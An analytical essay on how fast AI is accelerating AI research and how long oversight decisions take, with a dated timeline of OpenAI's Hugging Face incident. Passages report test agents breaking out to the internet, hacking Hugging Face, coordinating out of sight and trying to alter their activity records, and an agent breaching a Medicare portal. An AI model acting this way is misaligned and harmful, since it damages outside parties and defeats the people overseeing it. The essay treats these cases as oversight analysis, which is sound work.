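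*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well between 1 and 1,024 agents could rebuild existing software in six hours without internet access. On pandoc, a document converter, one agent's program passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Larger groups also reached a given score sooner. The program built by 128 agents passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, while the one built by 8 agents took until the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents therefore worked about three times faster, although that ratio is very rough because the checks were half an hour apart. Software with many separate features is also probably easier to divide among agents than research is.

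Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, did find that scores peaked as teams grew. They ran single teams of up to 100 agents for 12 hours on four tasks, including machine learning and chip programming. Between 64 and 100 agents, the score fell on all four. Dividing the 100 agents into ten separate teams and keeping the best team's result raised the score by 8% to 30%. Agents often copied each other. In one team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This spreads good ideas through a small team, but makes a large team converge on one approach too early. The exact team size at which scores peak is unreliable, because there were only a few runs at each of the larger sizes and the biggest teams used a message board that listed only recent and unread posts.

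*AIRA2*, by Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta (2026), tested 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents, each with its own chip, on machine learning competitions. After 72 hours, one agent ranked on average at the 63.5th percentile of human competitors, four agents at the 76.5th and eight at the 76.0th. Eight agents that didn't share results levelled off sooner than one agent, but at about the same score.

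Better organisation does raise the limit. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and took specialised roles produced low-level chip programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from independent agents. But Wang and colleagues found that putting one agent in charge made teams perform worse, because the other agents had to wait for it.

Some of these experiments also compare many agents working briefly with one agent working for longer, and the results fit poorly with the idea that one researcher working for ten days beats ten working for one day. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, gave one agent the same total budget as four independent agents. The four did no better at improving the training of nanochat, another small language model, but they did 10% to 21% better on three other problems. On a task that Wang and colleagues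 tested, two agents working together for 6 hours beat one working for 12. Doubling the single agent's time raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7.

This seems to be because current agents use long stretches of time badly. Tan and colleagues found that as an agent's record of past attempts grew, it made smaller changes and reasoned less. Starting afresh from the best solution so far improved a stalled agent's score by 4.5%, compared with 1.6% if it carried on. Making such an agent ten times faster might just get it stuck ten times sooner. Serial speed will bring its full benefit only when agents can keep making progress on long projects, but the success of such a simple reset suggests that the weakness can be fixed.

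### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

None of these experiments shows what happens when a huge workforce is also much faster than people. In May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland approached this with a thought experiment, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. It compares three imaginary companies that have the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year:

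| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp represents a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 automated researchers that each work 50 times faster than a person, so each does 50 years of work in one calendar year.

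Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of a year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week, which makes SlowCorp at least ten times less productive. AutomatedCorp has the same 50-fold advantage in time over NormalCorp that NormalCorp has over SlowCorp, a much larger advantage in staff numbers and a roughly similar one in quality. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should make algorithmic progress at least about 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many researcher-years as NormalCorp, so even a 20-fold speedup allows for very large losses.

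Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be severely hampered but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where more and faster labour stops helping.

Extra staff may help less as a company grows. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by using a fivefold cut in staff but a 50-fold increase. If output scales with the number of staff to the power of 0.7 for the cut and 0.3 for the increase, both change output by a factor of about three. A commenter still objected that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought 10 insights more likely than 20. The reply was that these researchers are also 50 times faster. Even with an exponent of 0.4, presented in the reply as a harsh penalty, 50 times as many workers are equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed. The copies would then contribute a tenth as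 much as the 50-fold serial speed. The scenario also assumes that developers have already overcome the lack of diversity among copies.

Another commenter doubted the starting intuition about SlowCorp. It has 625,000 chips for every researcher, and a normal large training run would not finish in the week it has. Companies have developed their research methods around today's ratio of staff to compute, so part of SlowCorp's trouble is that those methods don't suit it. If every company had always worked under such constraints, researchers would have made training runs much more parallel and automated more of their experiments. SlowCorp would then do better, though it is hard to guess how much. AutomatedCorp would have plenty of time to adapt its methods, so the objection mainly weakens the inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp.

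Compute may also limit the gain, since AutomatedCorp has no more of it than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland liken this worry to growing wheat, where a hundred times more water on the same land would not help much. They doubt that the limit matters much here, because AI research has kept progressing while its compute grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years. The comparison between the companies is a good reason to take a large speed-up seriously, but the figures of 10 and 20 are guesses.

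### What extra reviewers can cover

Copies and speed put different demands on the people who review the research. Suppose the company runs 4,000 copies at a person's pace. It can do 100 projects like the worked example at the same time, with 40 copies on each, and they all finish on day 21. That is far too many for one group of reviewers. But because the projects are independent, the company can divide the reviewing as it divided the research, by hiring 100 groups and giving each a project.

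Now suppose the company runs only 40 copies, each ten times faster. The first project finishes after 2.1 days, and the next one builds on its result. By day 21, ten projects have finished in sequence. With ten boards, each taking a new result when it is free, the company could review every result and get a decision every 2.1 days. But each decision would still come 21 days after the result it concerned, when ten later projects already depended on that result. If every project included five days of training runs, three later projects would depend on it. Adding boards would not reduce the number of dependent projects in either case.

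Extra copies can cause problems for a slow board. In the worked project, the first 40 copies cut the time from 60 days to 21, leaving the board less time to decide. Running more projects at once also makes an early surprise more likely. If each project has a 1% chance of producing a result the board urgently needs to know about, 100 projects have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Extra reviewers also have to notice different things. If three reviewers each miss a certain flaw 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three could miss it once in ten. Some reviewers would also have to examine what teams of agents do together, because checking each agent separately is not enough. In a study summarised on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, teams of AI agents produced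 more effective solutions than individual agents did, but the teams' solutions were less aligned with what people intend.

A company can increase serial speed without starting new copies. If it switched the 40 copies from a person's pace to a fast mode 2.5 times quicker, and no training runs delayed them, the project would take 8.4 days instead of 21. The copies could then finish two projects, the second building on the first, before the board answered. A report to the board that counted only running agents would show no change.

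## Estimating how much AI progress happens while a decision waits

The number of automated researchers and the speed at which they think describe the effort that goes into the research. The board also needs an estimate of the result, which is how much better the company's AI will be by day 21. The simplest estimate multiplies the length of the wait by the acceleration factor, the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate before AI did much of the research:

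progress during the wait = decision latency × acceleration factor

If AI improves 1.9 times as fast as it used to, the board's 21 days contain about 40 days of progress at the earlier rate. If it improves ten times as fast, they contain 210 days.

| Wait | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 1.9 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.3 days | 1.9 days | 3 days | 10 days |
| 21 days | 27 days | 40 days | 63 days | 210 days |
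| 90 days | 117 days | 171 days | 270 days | 900 days |
| 1 year | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 3 years | 10 years |

The evidence for these factors differs a lot. METR estimated the factor of 1.9 from the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The factor of 10 comes from a mathematical model of what could happen after AI takes over all AI research.

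If AI progress became 1.9 times as fast, the board would have to answer within about 11 days (21 divided by 1.9) for no more to change than used to change in 21 days. If progress became 3 times as fast, it would have to answer within seven days.

The board should use the factor for the models already at work, since it is still holding back the new one. If that factor rises during the wait, the formula gives too low an answer, and the board should multiply by the average factor instead. For example, if the factor climbs steadily from 1.9 to 3 over the 90 days a regulator needs, it averages 2.45, and the wait contains about 220 days of progress rather than 171. For a board that needs only the first 21 days, the correction is about three days.

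Progress also comes in jumps. One three-month training run may finish on day 20 of a wait, and another on day 2 of the next. The formula gives an average over many waits, so any single wait could contain much more or much less progress.

### Why progress lags behind thinking speed

Serial speed can't replace the acceleration factor in the formula, because automated researchers who think 30 times as fast as people still have to test their ideas. The tests use compute, and thinking faster doesn't give the company more of it. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Ideas also get harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has required more and more research labour.

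Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up part of a job, just as it limits the gain from dividing part of a job among many workers. Suppose a round of research takes 30 days, with 20 days of reading, thinking and coding and 10 days of waiting for experiments. If the reading, thinking and coding go 30 times faster, they take 16 hours, and the round takes 10.7 days, which makes the research 2.8 times as fast. Even if they took no time, the research would be only three times as fast, because the experiments would still take 10 days.

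To speed up a round more than threefold, the researchers would have to spend less time waiting for experiments. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, or choose better ones. To make the whole round 20 times faster, they would need to cut the 10 days of waiting to less than one.

In March 2024, Forethought, the research group where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, asked five AI researchers how far such savings might go. All five were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the interviews. Forethought asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which is a 900-fold increase in labour. The company's compute would keep growing as before, with enough extra to run the copies.

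Each researcher first estimated how much sooner the copies would have finished a real project that had taken at least a month. They then did the same for the amount of AI progress that would normally take three, ten and 30 years. Their estimates for the overall pace ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal rate, and they stressed how unsure they were. Over the board's 21 days, that range equals 42 to 420 days of progress at the normal rate.

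Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One argued that extra thinking would not bring enormous gains because the company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for hardware. They disagreed most about how much better the experiments could be. One thought that people already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how well anyone could choose. Another thought that a few experiments probably account for most of the value, and that the copies might find more of those.

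Smaller experiments would help only if their results held for larger models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested the idea only on the small models could have dropped a very useful method.

The interviews are now mainly of historical interest. Forethought found the five people through its own contacts, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The five also answered before agents were doing much research. But they knew what had taken up time in their own projects, and none of them expected 900 times the labour to bring close to 900 times the progress.

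### METR's measurement at Anthropic

By 2026, METR had assessed the acceleration at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, its staff held about 15 interviews at the company and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also shared results for unreleased models.

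METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Over the board's 21 days, that interval gives between 32 and 59 days of progress at the earlier rate.

That interval leaves out uncertainty about the method. With other reasonable analysis choices, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

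The estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the unreleased models, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.) The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then carried on at the old pace, as someone could from the public models alone. A regulator who sees only what companies release may therefore notice an acceleration later than the company's board does, and underestimate it.

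METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed a good deal in late 2025. If the contributions are additive, AI supplies about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the factor would be about 1.2 without it. The cause doesn't affect how much changes during one wait, but it matters for later waits because AI's contribution could grow as the models improve, while a company may gain from better management only once.

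It is harder to settle whether the index measures the right thing. AECI covers well-specified tasks that a computer can check, and many of its benchmarks are close to their maximum scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the futurist Naam, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could do with 80% success grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. This is a good reason to be careful about what "40 days of progress" means for messy work. METR lists the same concern, but also has evidence that AECI sometimes rose more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

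Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential. METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold progress back. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

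People who had full access also disagreed. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, most of the project's staff concluded that progress had roughly doubled, but substantial disagreement remained within the team. More access would give a regulator a better estimate, but evidently not an exact one.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had already passed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Over 21 days, speedups of 1.97 and 2 both give about six weeks of progress, so the difference matters only if a rule takes effect at exactly 2.

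### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The estimate rests on three assumptions:

1. **Better algorithms are only part of AI progress.** The rest comes from more training compute, which has not sped up. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total (half of 3, plus half of 1, is 2). If algorithms used to supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.
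2. **Labour is only part of what improves algorithms.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in a standard economic formula where the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. **Ideas get harder to find.** After several months of faster progress, the company has already used up more of the easy ideas. Keeping up the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten.

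Any error in the overall factor grows at each step. With half of progress coming from algorithms, and before any allowance for harder ideas, the first two steps give:

| Overall factor | Improvement in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times |
| 1.9 | 2.8 times as fast | 7.8 times |
| 3 | 5 times as fast | 25 times |

If AI caused only 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the 7.8 falls to about six.

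In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave a similar figure, estimating that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what staff had said a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

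Cotra finds the match between 10 and 12 surprisingly close. It is probably partly luck, since modest changes to the assumptions could change the 10 to four or 25, and people often misjudge how long work would have taken them without a tool. But both figures are well above two, and any plausible version of the argument gives a larger number for labour than for progress.

Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), started from the amount of code produced. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If half of a researcher's work had been something other than coding, and each piece of code still needed as much of that other work, even instant coding could only have doubled output. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work limited output less than that. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone make researchers more than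 twice as productive, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and a commenter on Kwa's argument described how easier coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

A tenfold uplift in Cotra's sense means higher serial speed, so each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Over the board's 21 days, the company's staff would then do 210 days of work but produce only about 40 days of AI progress, because compute is fixed and new ideas get harder to find.

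Under the same square-root rule, if only the copies' 30-fold speed counted, algorithms would improve about 5.5 times as fast and AI as a whole about 3.2 times as fast. If all 900 times the labour counted, AI as a whole would improve about 15 times as fast. The true effect would probably lie between 3.2 and 15, because extra copies add less than extra speed. Both figures are within the range of 2 to 20 that the interviewees gave in 2024.

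### When the acceleration feeds on itself

The acceleration factor used so far measures the recent past. But if AI progress makes automated researchers better, and better researchers make AI progress faster, the factor could keep rising. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year, and METR saw a considerable risk of further acceleration. Chan and colleagues model what would happen after full automation, when AI systems do all the research and people no longer limit it.

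Their model follows the quality of a company's software, *A*, which can mean how cheaply a model runs or how much capability the company gets from a given amount of training. With *E* for the amount of research labour, the rate of improvement is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Under full automation, labour grows in proportion to *A*, because a model twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to *A*^(λ−β).

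Whether progress speeds up or slows then depends on the ratio of the two exponents, *r* = λ/β. If *r* is greater than 1, each improvement adds more than enough labour to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress speeds up. If *r* equals 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if *r* is below 1, progress slows.

Chan and colleagues average historical estimates for three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. The second takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress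 at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The historical data leave *r* very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress slows down. At *r* = 0.73, with β unchanged, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take about eight years instead of 17 months.

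The 17-month estimate is uncertain even if *r* is right. A λ of 1.40 means that twice the labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with teams duplicating each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponent of 3/4 gives a factor of 1.7. With that exponent and the same *r*, progress would still accelerate but would take about 30 months to become ten times as fast. But the model starts from today's pace, and replacing a few thousand people with millions of automated researchers would presumably raise the pace at once.

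Compute is the largest omission. The historical estimates come from years when companies' compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more hardware. Chan and colleagues cite research suggesting that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers already predict some results from very small models, but others appear only at full scale.

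The tenfold rate also applies only to software. If software and compute each supply half of today's progress, and compute keeps growing as before, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast as today. The board's 21 days would then contain about 116 days of progress rather than 210.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam doubts that the feedback is currently strong enough, and estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that automation has not yet reached the necessary level, but think the newest systems are probably getting close. The disagreement matters a great deal for forecasts of the next few years but much less for a decision this month, because at a factor of 1.9 the board already has 40 days of progress to deal with, whether or not the acceleration can sustain itself.

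In the model, the simple formula becomes misleading when the acceleration factor rises sharply during the wait. In continuous form, the factor *t* months after full automation is roughly 1/(1 − *t*/19). Adding up the progress day by day over a 21-day wait gives 41 days instead of 40 if the factor starts at 1.9, and about 260 instead of 210 if it starts at 10. For a 90-day wait that starts at 10, the total can't be calculated, because modeled progress becomes infinite after 58 days. Chan and colleagues point out that infinite progress is impossible, since researchers have to solve some problems in order and hardware has a maximum speed. Predictions beyond the tenfold rate deserve little trust, because the model reaches that rate less than two months before it breaks down.

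### Delays that no intelligence removes

One objection to these forecasts is that some experiments take time. A training run on fixed hardware needs a certain number of steps, and a more intelligent researcher can't make the chips go faster. If enough AI research depends on such experiments, the acceleration factor will level off no matter how good the automated researchers become.

The objection can't reduce the estimate of 1.9, because METR measured progress at a company that was already waiting for real experiments and training runs. Subtracting something from 1.9 for slow experiments would count that delay twice. The objection is a reason to doubt a factor of 10, however. In the 30-day example, a third of the time goes to experiments, so the factor could not exceed three unless the researchers found ways to need less experimental time.

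Chan and colleagues mention two ways to do that: improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, and making training more efficient so that a given capability requires less training. It is unclear how much these would help. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

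Slow training runs give the people who oversee internal research some useful time. A 90-day run is long enough for four 21-day decisions, and the company knows on the first day that a new model is coming. But runs can overlap. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or about one every month or two. A board that needs 21 days would have just enough time to consider each model before the next arrived.

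That time is available only for decisions about a training run. If the research groups improve the agents' tools or train an existing model further, the improvement can be in use the same afternoon. The board in the example is deciding whether more people may use a model that has already finished training, so the slow part of the work is over before the board's 21 days begin.

Regulators of wider use gain more time from physical delays. One researcher Forethought interviewed pointed out that robotics, protein research and fusion all need real-world data, which arrives slowly however much thinking is available. New drugs and machines would take time to test and build even if AI designed them in a day. But protective measures can be slower still. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture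 a vaccine and give it to each patient. In such cases, slow physical work leaves regulators with less time.

### Slow organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a different argument for expecting AI's effects to be gradual. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

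This seems mostly right for society at large. A hospital that wants to use a new model has to buy it, test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If the pace of AI progress doubled next year, the hospital would not do all this in half the time. A regulator of medical AI may therefore have months or years after a capability arrives before it is widely used, and the formula would greatly exaggerate how much changes for patients while the regulator decides.

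AI companies adopt their own models far more quickly, because their staff know how to use them and nobody has to negotiate a contract. Most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic came from models that the public could not yet use. A board that oversees internal research therefore has almost none of the extra time that slow adoption gives a hospital regulator.

These companies still face organisational delay, since people choose the research direction and judge the results. Staff told METR that AI speeds up the research mainly by assisting them, and that it cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Agents are also weakest at open-ended work. As long as progress depends on human judgement, it can't get very far ahead of the people who exercise that judgement, which benefits overseers.

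But the measured factor of 1.9 also includes this delay, and a company has strong reasons to reduce the delay. Handing a decision to an AI system removes some of the waiting that kept the factor low. METR heard of early signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. A board that relies on its own researchers to slow progress should therefore check how many research decisions people still make.

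Regulators can't always count on slow adoption to give them time, because an internal AI system can cause harm outside the company before any customer has it. About 1,200 agents working on security tests inside OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. They coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

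## Measuring how long human decisions take

The 21 days in the board example are an assumption. A real company can measure its own wait from the dated records people leave when they answer alerts, write reports, hold meetings and change who may use a model. These records are usually spread across several teams, and combining them can show that the wait began long before anyone thought.

### Five stages and the records that time them

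Decision latency has five stages. The first begins with the sign itself, and each of the others begins when the previous one ends:

| Stage | Ends when | Where to find the date | Days in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A person first sees the sign | Alert logs, tickets, chat messages | 2 |
| Understanding | Someone works out what the sign means and what people have to decide | The first written message or report that states it | 5 |
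| Reaching those with authority | The request is in front of people who can decide | Emails, board papers | 4 |
| Deliberating | Those people give an answer | Minutes | 17 |
| Carrying out | The company's systems behave as the answer requires | Access logs, job schedules | 0 |

The last column adds invented detail to the board example. In a test, the new model runs experiments much better than the old one. A tester reads the result two days later, then takes five more days to confirm it and realise that every research group will want the model. The head of research then makes the request, and staff take four days to turn it into a board paper. The directors read it, ask questions and meet over the next 17 days, and their permission takes effect at once. The total is 28 days, but everyone involved would probably remember 21 because they would count from the request.

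Understanding is the hardest stage to put a date on, because nobody logs the moment when they see what something means. The date when they first state it in writing is a workable substitute. It may be a few days late, but it is more reliable than asking people months later when they understood.

Meeting minutes show only when deliberation ended. To find out how much of the 17 days the directors spent thinking, the company also needs the dates of their questions and the answers. If the last answer arrived on day 6 and the meeting was on day 17, the board spent 11 days waiting for the meeting.

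Carrying out the decision takes no time in the example because the answer is a permission. Carrying out a refusal or an order to stop can take much longer, since staff have to find every running job, end it and check that nothing has restarted. The end date should be when the last job stopped, which may be days after the order.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies record every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still undo it. The paper also calls for companies to publish how long checking took. If each entry in the record were dated, a company could time most of the five stages without an investigation.

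Decisions don't always go through the stages in order. People may notice a sign, misunderstand it, decide to do nothing, and come back to it a month later. The time should be counted from the original sign, or each misunderstanding would restart the count and make the organisation look faster than it was.

It is also easy to be unfair in the other direction, because after a disaster someone can nearly always find an early log entry that looks like a warning. Most such entries lead nowhere, so a company should decide in advance what counts as a sign and apply the same rule to cases that turned out harmless.

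### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to August 2026

The best-documented case so far is the intrusion into Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. Most of the dates for this case come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports the June alert, and Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports the August pauses.

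| Date | What people knew or decided | Days since first trace |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Nothing yet; this is the date of the first trace in OpenAI's published timeline | 0 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents using the internet without permission | 14 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts on-call staff, who let the evaluation continue | 46 |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after an outage; evaluations later resume | 54 |
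| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion | 65 |
| 19 July | After another alert, OpenAI investigates and begins to stop the evaluation runs | 68 |
| 20 July | Investigators connect the activity to Hugging Face | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement | 70 |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses work on its Astra model that does not meet new security requirements | 87 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold | 98 |
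| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 106 |

Noticing took about two weeks. Another 54 days, four fifths of the 68-day total, passed before OpenAI began to stop the runs. Deliberating and starting to carry out the decision took less than a day. OpenAI began stopping the runs a day before it had connected them to Hugging Face, so once its staff were worried, they did not wait until they understood everything.

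The 54 days are harder to divide between understanding the sign and getting it to people with authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a brief from a UN scientific panel, according to which engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. By that account, understanding was the slow stage. But OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' unauthorised message board, part of which another team had seen in late May. That looks more like a failure to pass information on. Both problems probably contributed. A company would fix the first by analysing alerts better and the second by sending them to the right people.

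The number of tests may also have slowed employees' understanding of the results. In the article carried by Business Standard, Reuters reports that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that employees struggled to keep up with the data.

On-call staff noticed and considered the June alert, but they let the evaluation continue because of a misunderstanding. Nothing suggests that they were slow to decide. If they had stopped the evaluation then, the latency would have been about 46 days instead of 68, and the stop would have come two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

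The later pauses are harder to time. Yicai's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026) reports that OpenAI immediately suspended some frontier-model work in research clusters where the models might run code. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update that it had also deactivated and encrypted the pre-release model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. The start date of the two-week training pause is not public, and the company did not answer when Reuters asked. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that training had resumed by 18 August, so the pause must have begun by 4 August, which is 16 days after the 19 July alert and 84 days after the first trace.

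The restrictions on Astra were partly a separate decision. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reached that view of Astra in early August and announced the restrictions on 7 August, so the steps after understanding the evidence took no more than a week. How long OpenAI took to notice and understand the evidence is unknown.

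OpenAI is developing a monitoring system that should alert people within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour and would require 20% more computing power, according to ARY News. In this incident, such an alert would have removed nearly all of the two weeks it took people to notice, but the other 54 days would have remained if nothing else had changed. An earlier and clearer alert might also have helped people understand what they were seeing, though the June alert is a reason not to count on that.

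Speed still matters at the end of the process. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents carried out much of the intrusion within 13 hours. No board could have met in that time. On-call staff could have acted, but only if they had already understood the warning sign and had the authority to stop the runs.

### What a reporting deadline covers

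An outside authority can't begin to decide until it knows about an incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in November. The delay was two to four months, depending on the exact dates. For the government, all of it counts as time taken to notice the breach, whether OpenAI spent it discovering the breach or deciding whom to tell.

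Legislators have tried to shorten this delay with reporting deadlines. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on the most capable AI models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Their deadlines for a first report are:

| Rule | Event | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
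| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

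Each deadline covers only one of the five stages, getting the news to someone with authority. The clock starts when the company knows about the incident, so the time spent noticing and understanding it isn't counted. Deliberating and carrying out the decision happen after the report, and none of these rules sets a deadline for the authority to respond.

A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident does not limit the time before that, as the Hugging Face case shows. If OpenAI's knowledge dates from 20 July, when investigators made the connection, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, a five-day deadline on 25 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, which would have met all three, but 69 days had already passed since the first trace.

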